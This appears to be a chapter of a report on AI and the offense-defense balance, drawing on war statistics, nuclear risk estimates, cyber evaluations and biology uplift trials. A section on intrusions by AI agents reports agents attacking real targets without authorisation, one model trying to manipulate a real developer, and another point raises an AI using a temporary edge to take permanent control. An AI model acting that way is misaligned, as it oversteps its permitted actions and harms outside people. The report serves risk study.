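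Many writers on security object to the idea that a technology inherently favors offense or defense. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. They still think attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything.

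An essay on the blog The Course Correct goes further and calls the idea of a single offense-defense balance a misconception. The balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose, so two states that could attack each other have two balances. Suppose the first state would have to spend three times as much on attacking as the second would on defending, while the second could attack for a sixth of what the first would have to spend on defending. Multiplying the ratios (3 × 1/6) gives 1/2, so the rivalry favors attack overall, even though the second state is well defended.

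An invention that is defensive when considered alone can increase the total danger, because a defense against one enemy can help another attack. In the essay's example, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. One of its neighbors has secret biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would contain the disease, so the neighbor no longer has that reason not to attack.

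These objections are good reasons not to assign AI a single balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. But the objections don't make the concept useless. Sean Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, though he thinks the continuing disputes over how to define and measure the balance are reason to reformulate the theory. To estimate a hazard rate, one can estimate s separately for each kind of attack and attacker, then add up the resulting hazards. The objection about two-way rivalries is also weaker for a lone terrorist, as the essay acknowledges, because it is clear who the attacker is.

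Even where a balance exists, moving it toward defense may not make everyone safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both are best off when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and less destructive. The worst case in the model lies in between, where states need large arsenals to deter attacks and wars are larger and longer. As the advantage shifts from defense to offense, welfare therefore falls and then rises.

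If this is right, a modest improvement in defense could leave two rival states worse off if it moved them from a large offensive advantage to an intermediate one. That could matter for AI risk if states with advanced AI become such rivals. But the result depends on wars becoming smaller as offense gets easier. When a single attack can kill tens of millions of people, an easier attack is not necessarily less destructive. Most terrorists also have no arsenal or territory for a defender to threaten in return.

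## Have earlier technologies shifted the balance toward attackers?

Formal models can favor attackers or defenders, depending on their assumptions about targets and repairs. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) instead argues from history that even technological revolutions have barely moved the balance. If he is right, anyone who expects AI to give attackers a large advantage has to explain why AI differs from computers, tanks and gene sequencing.

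Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, and by 2020 terrorists could use a phone to access more computing power than IBM had ever produced by the 1970s. Yet viruses and ransomware never threatened a large share of the internet's economic value. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with growth in the economy and in its online share. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper, but the frequency and damage of biological attacks did not noticeably change. Tabarrok's longest data series, the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013, varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

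Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders, for example, must hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security themselves. His follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any remedy that cost less than losing its carriers.

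This is a good argument against predicting a new era of destruction just because a new weapon has appeared. But it holds only if an affordable remedy exists and defenders survive long enough to adopt it.

### What a flat death rate can hide

Technology has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders in both directions. In a reply to Tabarrok, Ben Stewart notes that castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, and that machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War. NDU Press (2021) also describes a constantly shifting balance, but attributes the shifts to social, economic and political changes as well as technology.

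Deaths in war need not follow shifts in the offense-defense balance. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe objects that the death rate is global, while a balance holds only between particular opponents. Easier attacks may cause more wars, but easier defense may make wars longer, and either can raise the death toll. Stewart concludes that Tabarrok's data support the narrower claim that shifts in the balance have not been the main influence on how often and how intensely people fight.

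The computing data have a similar problem. People put money and records online only as far as they can protect them. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, greatly helped defenders and made online commerce possible. Without it there would have been less commerce to attack, so damage relative to use might have looked just as stable.

Tabarrok's graph of war deaths also uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 looks as large as a rise from 10 to 100. Much of the line lies between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With today's population, that range would be about 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

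O'Keefe sees an upward trend in the worst conflicts. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 were unprecedented before 1600 but happened several times a century afterward. A reader suggested another explanation, that earlier wars could be just as deadly for the countries involved but were local and happened at different times, while the world wars involved much of the world at once. This change in scale would still matter for the hazard rate, because a catastrophe requires global damage.

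Even a truly flat average is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year of a war that killed a tenth of humanity. On average, it would add 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which is high compared with the historical record. But there would be a 54% chance that no such war happened between 1400 and 2013, and then the graph would show no sign of the danger.

Tabarrok's explanation for stability is also weakest for the attackers who worry pessimists most. As the cryptographer Wei Dai replied, a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. O'Keefe makes a similar point about AI systems, which might not need to protect themselves from a poisoned atmosphere. He adds that a temporary advantage is enough if the attacker uses it to take control permanently.

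### Has the danger of great wars fallen?

The decades since 1945 are the natural place to look for evidence that earlier technologies made the world safer. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, notes that several studies find that the risk of dying in battle has declined since the Second World War, while others find no convincing evidence of a change.

The dispute is hard to settle because the largest wars are rare. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Those that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change in either direction.

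*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests a model in which wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed distribution. The model fits the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 well, and most of its simulated histories contain a quiet period as long as the one since 1945. Clauset calculates that the current pattern would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. He told Nautilus, in *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model that included more information, such as where and why countries fought, might shorten that wait.

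These results give Tabarrok some support, because they suggest that the rate of great wars has not changed dramatically through two centuries of technological change. But a stable balance can still leave the yearly danger far above zero. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or a hazard of almost 0.6% a year.

### What a clean record can establish

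The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for setting an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials. *Missing data as data* states the rule as a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3/n.

The rule follows from the survival formula. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n × p is 3. At 95% confidence and assuming a constant rate, a century without a catastrophe therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3%. It takes 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out risks above 1%. Keeping the total risk under 1% per century requires a yearly risk of about one in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out risks above that level.

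The limit is much looser if the danger has been growing. If the hazard doubles every decade, nearly all the danger in a clean century comes from its last few decades, and the record rules out only a current hazard above about 21% a year. For a technology in wide use for just four years, even a constant yearly risk of 50% would be compatible with a clean record at the same confidence level.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety unless people have searched thoroughly for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Governments keep much of their offensive hacking secret, so the public record of cyberattacks is not the result of a thorough search. The lack of any recorded human extinction is no evidence of safety,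 because nobody would be left to record one.

The number of people who had a real opportunity also matters. The writer gwern, also replying to Tabarrok, considers nuclear weapons that nobody has deployed, such as multi-gigaton bombs and "salted" bombs designed to leave lasting fallout. Billions of people have never built one, but perhaps fewer than ten governments were ever in a position to try. If ten independent actors all decline, the chance that the next one would accept could still be as high as about 26%.

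### Nuclear weapons as a lasting hazard

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that has stayed dangerous for decades without an adequate defense. No country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps explain why. Tabarrok's theory predicts that defenders will buy any remedy that costs less than the damage it prevents, but nobody has found an effective remedy for such an attack.

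In the formula N × a × s, the chance that a large attack succeeds (s) has therefore stayed high. The hazard has been held down because few actors have the weapons and those few have strong reasons not to use them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. The main obstacle to making one is fissile material, which is scarce, unlike the everyday ingredients of Bostrom's "easy nukes".

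States that have nuclear weapons can expect retaliation if they use them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) can therefore count nuclear weapons as favoring defense, because they make it dangerous to conquer a country that has them, even though they also make it possible to destroy that country.

### How large is the yearly nuclear risk?

There has been no nuclear attack for more than 80 years, but this rules out only a constant yearly risk above about 3.7%, so researchers need other evidence to estimate the risk.

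In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

Another method is to break the path to war into steps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled the danger that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack. They estimated how often crises and false alarms occur, and used a fault tree, which works backward from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Their median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.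 The top of that range is hard to reconcile with history, since at a constant 7% a year the chance of going 60 years without such a war is about 1%.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. It estimated a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the United States and Russia.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Risk over a century at that rate |
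|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russia nuclear war by mistake | 0.9% | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |

These estimates cover different events and rest largely on judgment, so they are more useful for showing the range of informed opinion than for choosing a number. Even the lowest is far above the existential hazard from natural causes, though a war that kills 10 million people would not necessarily be existential.

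Nuclear risk also varies from month to month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), US intelligence assessed in fall 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. A few such crises could account for most of the danger in a decade, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

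Good policy could lower the risk without removing it. The median specialist in the survey thought that six feasible measures, including secure communications between leaders during crises, would together halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record shows that people can live with a dangerous technology for decades if few actors have it and those actors have reasons for restraint. Both conditions hold less well for AI. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost, whereas each additional bomb needs more fissile material. If nine states together create a 0.25% yearly risk of catastrophe, 900 actors with the same average chance of causing one would raise that risk to about 22%. Many of the new actors might also be harder to deter than states.

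Hardware is the closest equivalent to fissile material, because a copied model is useless without computers to run it on. But physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the amount of hardware needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and attackers can rent it. The need for chips is therefore likely to slow the spread of that capability only for a while, whereas the need for fissile material has lastingly limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

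The comparison is also too pessimistic because an AI system that finds software flaws can help repair them, whereas a nuclear bomb cannot intercept a missile. So s could fall for some AI-enabled attacks, though it never did for nuclear missiles.

### When the technology supplies the skill

Tabarrok's examples from computing and biology mostly show the effects of cheaper tools. A terrorist with a smartphone had plenty of computing power but still had to know how to break into a power grid. Reading a genome likewise became cheaper, but that didn't teach anyone to make a weapon. If skill was the main obstacle, a millionfold fall in the price of the tools could leave the number of capable actors, N, almost unchanged. The lack of a surge in attacks would then be unsurprising, and it would not show what happens when AI supplies the skill as well.

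This does not establish that attacks will surge. Some would-be attackers may lack materials, patience or a serious wish to cause a catastrophe, and AI makes defenders more skilled too. War on the Rocks notes that attempts to forecast changes in the offense-defense balance have often failed, so past predictions do not justify much confidence either way. The most relevant evidence will come from fields where AI already does work that used to require years of training, and hacking is the furthest along.

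## What has AI done to attack and defense in cybersecurity?

Attackers and defenders of computer systems already use AI, and their work leaves records from which researchers can count, for example, how many flaws defenders have found and how many they have fixed. Cybersecurity is therefore the first field with much evidence on which side gains as AI improves.

### The arguments for each side

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and considered how better AI would affect each. He expects AI to strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and he doesn't say which side will have the advantage overall.

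The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one success. Lohn imagines a weak AI attacker that has found a thousand ways into a system and a strong AI defender that has blocked a million. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Even if the defender blocked a random 99.9% of all possible openings, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand still worked. But this result depends on the two sides searching independently, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

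Many attacks also need several successes in a row, because defenders can put one barrier behind another. With five independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 100,000 gets through. AI could let an attacker make 100,000 attempts, but each failure risks alerting the defender, who may be able to trace the attack to its source.

The best argument for defenders is that they control their own systems. They decide what software to run and which machines to connect, and they can search their code for flaws before anyone outside sees it. They also outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so a technique that one company detects may soon stop working against others. Lohn expects smaller organizations to benefit a great deal from AI. If expert-level systems become widely available, a small water company could configure its defenses as well as the best-protected large firms.

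But defenders also have to keep their systems running. They can't restart machines all day, and a faulty update can do as much harm as an attack, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Attackers can tolerate more failures, but they are already fast, so Lohn thinks defenders may have more to gain from AI's speed, especially in installing repairs.

### Simulated attacks

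AISI, the British institute that measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over completely. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

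AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

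AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a separate estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

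Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were becoming too easy to settle the question, since only six tasks took experts eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. More recently, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's newest model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

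None of this measures the chance of defeating a defender who fights back. In AISI's simulated networks, the attacker starts with access, nobody monitors the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. AISI plans to add active defenses to later tests. It also limited how much text the models could process, and they would probably have done better with more, so the results probably understate what they can do in these networks.

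### What AI has found and fixed

The American military research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws by themselves. In the final, the systems ran without human intervention, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition.

For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The detection and patching rates combine all the teams' results, so a defender with only one of the systems should expect lower rates.

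The systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and patched 11. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C, an older language that much basic infrastructure still uses.

Newer models found far more flaws in the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

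Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders, began with about 50 organizations. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

Large companies are fixing more security flaws too. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July. CyberScoop (2026) links the rise to discoveries by AI models. AI can also find weaknesses in how people set up their systems. In a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI found and fixed several such weaknesses, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

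### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

Progress looks much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the fixes. Anthropic scans this software with its models and reports what it finds to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
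|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share patched doubled, because Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for each one that maintainers patched. At that rate of patching, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The models had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, most of which nobody had yet checked.

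Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Businesses that used Anthropic's tools on their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Controlling the code therefore seems to be as much of an advantage as Lohn's review suggests, at least for organizations with staff to make the repairs.

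The backlog could be smaller than the table implies. Anthropic sent most of its reports without an independent check, and it misses some repairs that maintainers make quietly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found other problems. In September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

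In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thinks there is "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic says it is waiting because the details would help attackers until people have installed the patches. Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results don't settle that, because they mostly concern carrying out attacks.

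Even the patched flaws may still be open on many computers, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

### What attackers have done with AI

Criminals have started to use AI in real attacks. RUSI summarizes several reports from 2026:

- In May, Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped develop the attack.
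- In June, Anthropic documented growing use of its models to develop malicious software and to steal passwords and data.
- In July, OpenAI said it had disrupted a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and impersonation fraud.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will "almost certainly" keep making intrusions more effective and efficient. It also expects the spread of open and commercial models to let a wider range of people attempt them. In terms of the hazard formula, it expects both the number of capable actors and their success rate to rise.

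These reports show that criminals use AI, but not how much more often they succeed with it. Most documented cases involve closed models, perhaps partly because misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect.

Records of which flaws attackers exploit show the overall effect better. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

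The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication barely changed, so attackers probably sped up mainly on flaws they exploit later than that.

The falling share of flaws that attackers exploit offers limited reassurance, because AI could lower it by helping researchers publish thousands of minor flaws, even if attackers did as much damage as before. The number of successful attacks and the damage they do are better measures of the hazard. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, often in small add-ons. Such flaws can lead to plenty of crime but are unlikely to start a global disaster.

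Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a sharper increase, from 71 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The two companies count different sets of flaws, and both sell protection against them. Rapid7's increase came before Mythos Preview existed, so the newest models can't explain it.

### Intrusions by AI agents

Some of the attackers in 2026 were AI systems that nobody had told to attack real targets. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, cites Hugging Face's use of open-weight models as evidence that defenders need them, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

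AISI had its own incident later that month while testing seven models on two simulated networks. Some of the agents took what AISI describes as sustained action against real people and organizations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

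In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target relies on.

One run in twelve is a high rate, but AISI had told these models to practice hacking, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use. Both real incidents combined carelessness with unauthorized action by AI. People set agents to work on attacks, and the barriers around the agents failed. Limits on which customers may use a model would not have prevented either incident, because the agents belonged to a developer and a government institute.

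### The case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting AI's hacking abilities makes people less safe. He writes that defenders already outnumber attackers, have far more computer chips and control the software under attack. He thinks AI has less to offer skilled, well-funded attackers, who can already break into any organization they choose, than it offers defenders, who are losing and have every reason to adopt it. He adds that AI has been good at deceiving people for several years and has not transformed crime.

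On this view, restrictions on closed models mostly hurt defenders, since attackers can use open-weight models that are only months behind and that nobody monitors. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, watch for abuse and respond quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he worries more about the world's servers running on models that China controls.

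The Hugging Face incident, less than two weeks after Saxe published, supports part of his case because safeguards on closed models hindered a company under attack. His claim that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models fits less well with the cases RUSI describes.

A larger weakness is that the argument covers only skilled attackers. Even if AI adds little to what the best hackers can do, it could let many more people do it. Access to better models also helps defenders only if they can act on what the models find. A volunteer who has asked Anthropic to send fewer reports doesn't need another tool that finds flaws, but one that wrote and tested reliable repairs could help a great deal. Saxe's own list of priorities includes outdated software, exposed administrator pages and accounts without a second login check, and organizations could fix many of these problems without a frontier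 model.

### A surge or a lasting advantage?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, more searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If that is happening, repeated searches of the same software should eventually find fewer flaws, and the backlog of repairs should shrink.

The backlog in open-source software is still growing. Evidence on how many flaws remain is mixed. In Firefox, a stronger model found more than ten times as many flaws as its predecessor, so the earlier search had missed most of them. But Garrity, citing curl's developer Daniel Stenberg, writes that Mythos Preview reported only five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that only one was a real vulnerability. Defenders may therefore find nearly all the flaws in some programs long before they do in others.

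Exploitation has not yet risen as fast as AI's hacking ability. If the number of exploited flaws kept growing by 10% every six months, it would take more than three and a half years to double, while AISI's measure of AI hacking ability doubles in about five months. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that hacking skill was not the only thing limiting attackers, who also need worthwhile targets and a way to profit.

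However, VulnCheck's figures end in June, before open-weight models could build complete exploits for Chrome, so they would not show a surge in late 2026. So far, the evidence fits a temporary period of extra danger better than a lasting advantage for attackers, since defenders who own their code and have enough staff are fixing flaws quickly.

The danger could last for others. Lohn notes that hardware flaws are hard to patch. If new flaws keep appearing faster than the slowest maintainers can fix them, attackers will always have some targets.

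### Could cyberattacks alone cause a catastrophe?

No cyberattack has come close to killing tens of millions of people or causing a comparable breakdown of institutions. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible, although criminals and states have disrupted hospitals, a fuel pipeline and electric grids.

Defenders can also limit the damage in advance by keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls, and by keeping nuclear weapons off the internet. Unlike patches, these measures work even against flaws that nobody has found.

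Such limits can weaken as people come to depend on AI. A self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel has no manual mode to fall back on, and workers who never run a system by hand may forget how. Shared software adds to the danger for the reasons Manheim gives.

To reach the threshold through hacking alone, an attacker would probably have to cut off power, water or food supplies across much of the world for weeks, while engineers worked to restore them. Taking over one small, undefended network in a simulation is very far from that. The high success rate of ordinary intrusions is therefore not a sound estimate of s, the chance that an attempt at catastrophe succeeds.

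Hacking seems more likely to contribute to another kind of catastrophe than to cause one on its own. Lohn says cyberattacks are usually less disastrous in themselves than nuclear war or engineered pathogens, but can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field. For example, hackers who stole and published a frontier model's weights might kill nobody directly but could help many people attempt other kinds of attack.

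## Is biology a case where defense stays behind?

Unlike a cyberattack, a contagious pathogen could kill tens of millions of people after a single release, as in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom". Many writers also think attackers have a lasting advantage in biology. If they are right, the yearly risk could stay well above zero even if defenders eventually gain the advantage in software.

### Why attackers may have the advantage

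In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two main reasons to expect attackers to stay ahead. Pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster before anyone can respond. Cures and vaccines are also slow and hard to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments must restrict access to AI systems that can engineer such weapons.

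If infections double every week, a ten-week delay in responding lets them grow about a thousandfold. In the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators first approved a fully tested vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. It took roughly another eleven months for half the world's people to receive a first dose.

Software vulnerabilities are easier to fix than biological ones. Once a patch exists, a company can copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost, even if some users are slow to install it. With a vaccine, a factory has to make every dose, a health worker has to give it, and some people will refuse it. Most vaccines also protect against only one disease, so a new pathogen usually means waiting for a new vaccine. Sotos's worry about a long series of attacks, each of which takes time to counter, is therefore especially relevant to biology.

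AI could speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think this will probably be an important part of the response. But clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time. Bengio and colleagues also say it remains uncertain whether AI in general favors offense or defense, a question on which Hendrycks and colleagues are more certain.

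### Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

The attacker's advantage after a release matters only if someone can make the weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can give detailed scientific advice, help users fix failed experiments, and match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But a would-be attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much an AI system's advice helps with those.

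The best way to measure how much AI helps someone acquire a biological weapon is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Early studies of this kind found small effects or none. Anthropic later found that its models gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring such a weapon. But all of these studies either tested planning or were small trials, and someone with a good plan may still fail in the lab.

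Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet. Participants received only goals and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

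Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

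So few people finished the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices and how much AI would help them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

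The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain supplies in secret or combine the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Newer models might also help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

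Suppose the number of capable actors, N, would otherwise double every two years. Multiplying N by 1.4 once would then equal about one extra year of growth, and multiplying it by 2.62 would equal almost three. That would be a modest change if it happened once, but it would matter much more if each new generation of models brought another increase of the same size.

### Novices or experts?

A trial of novices also can't show how much AI helps people who already have the skills. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could get the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. If 30,000 people could cause one and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years.

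Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient. Experts may benefit more from specialized AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of these tools in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of the designs these tools produce fail when scientists test them, so users still need a laboratory and the skill to run it.

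### What AI developers have concluded

In 2025, several developers decided they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under the company's safety framework. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it called a precaution. All three companies added safeguards. But a developer might be unable to rule out dangerous help whether the chance of it is small or large, so these decisions are poor evidence of how much the models add to the yearly risk.

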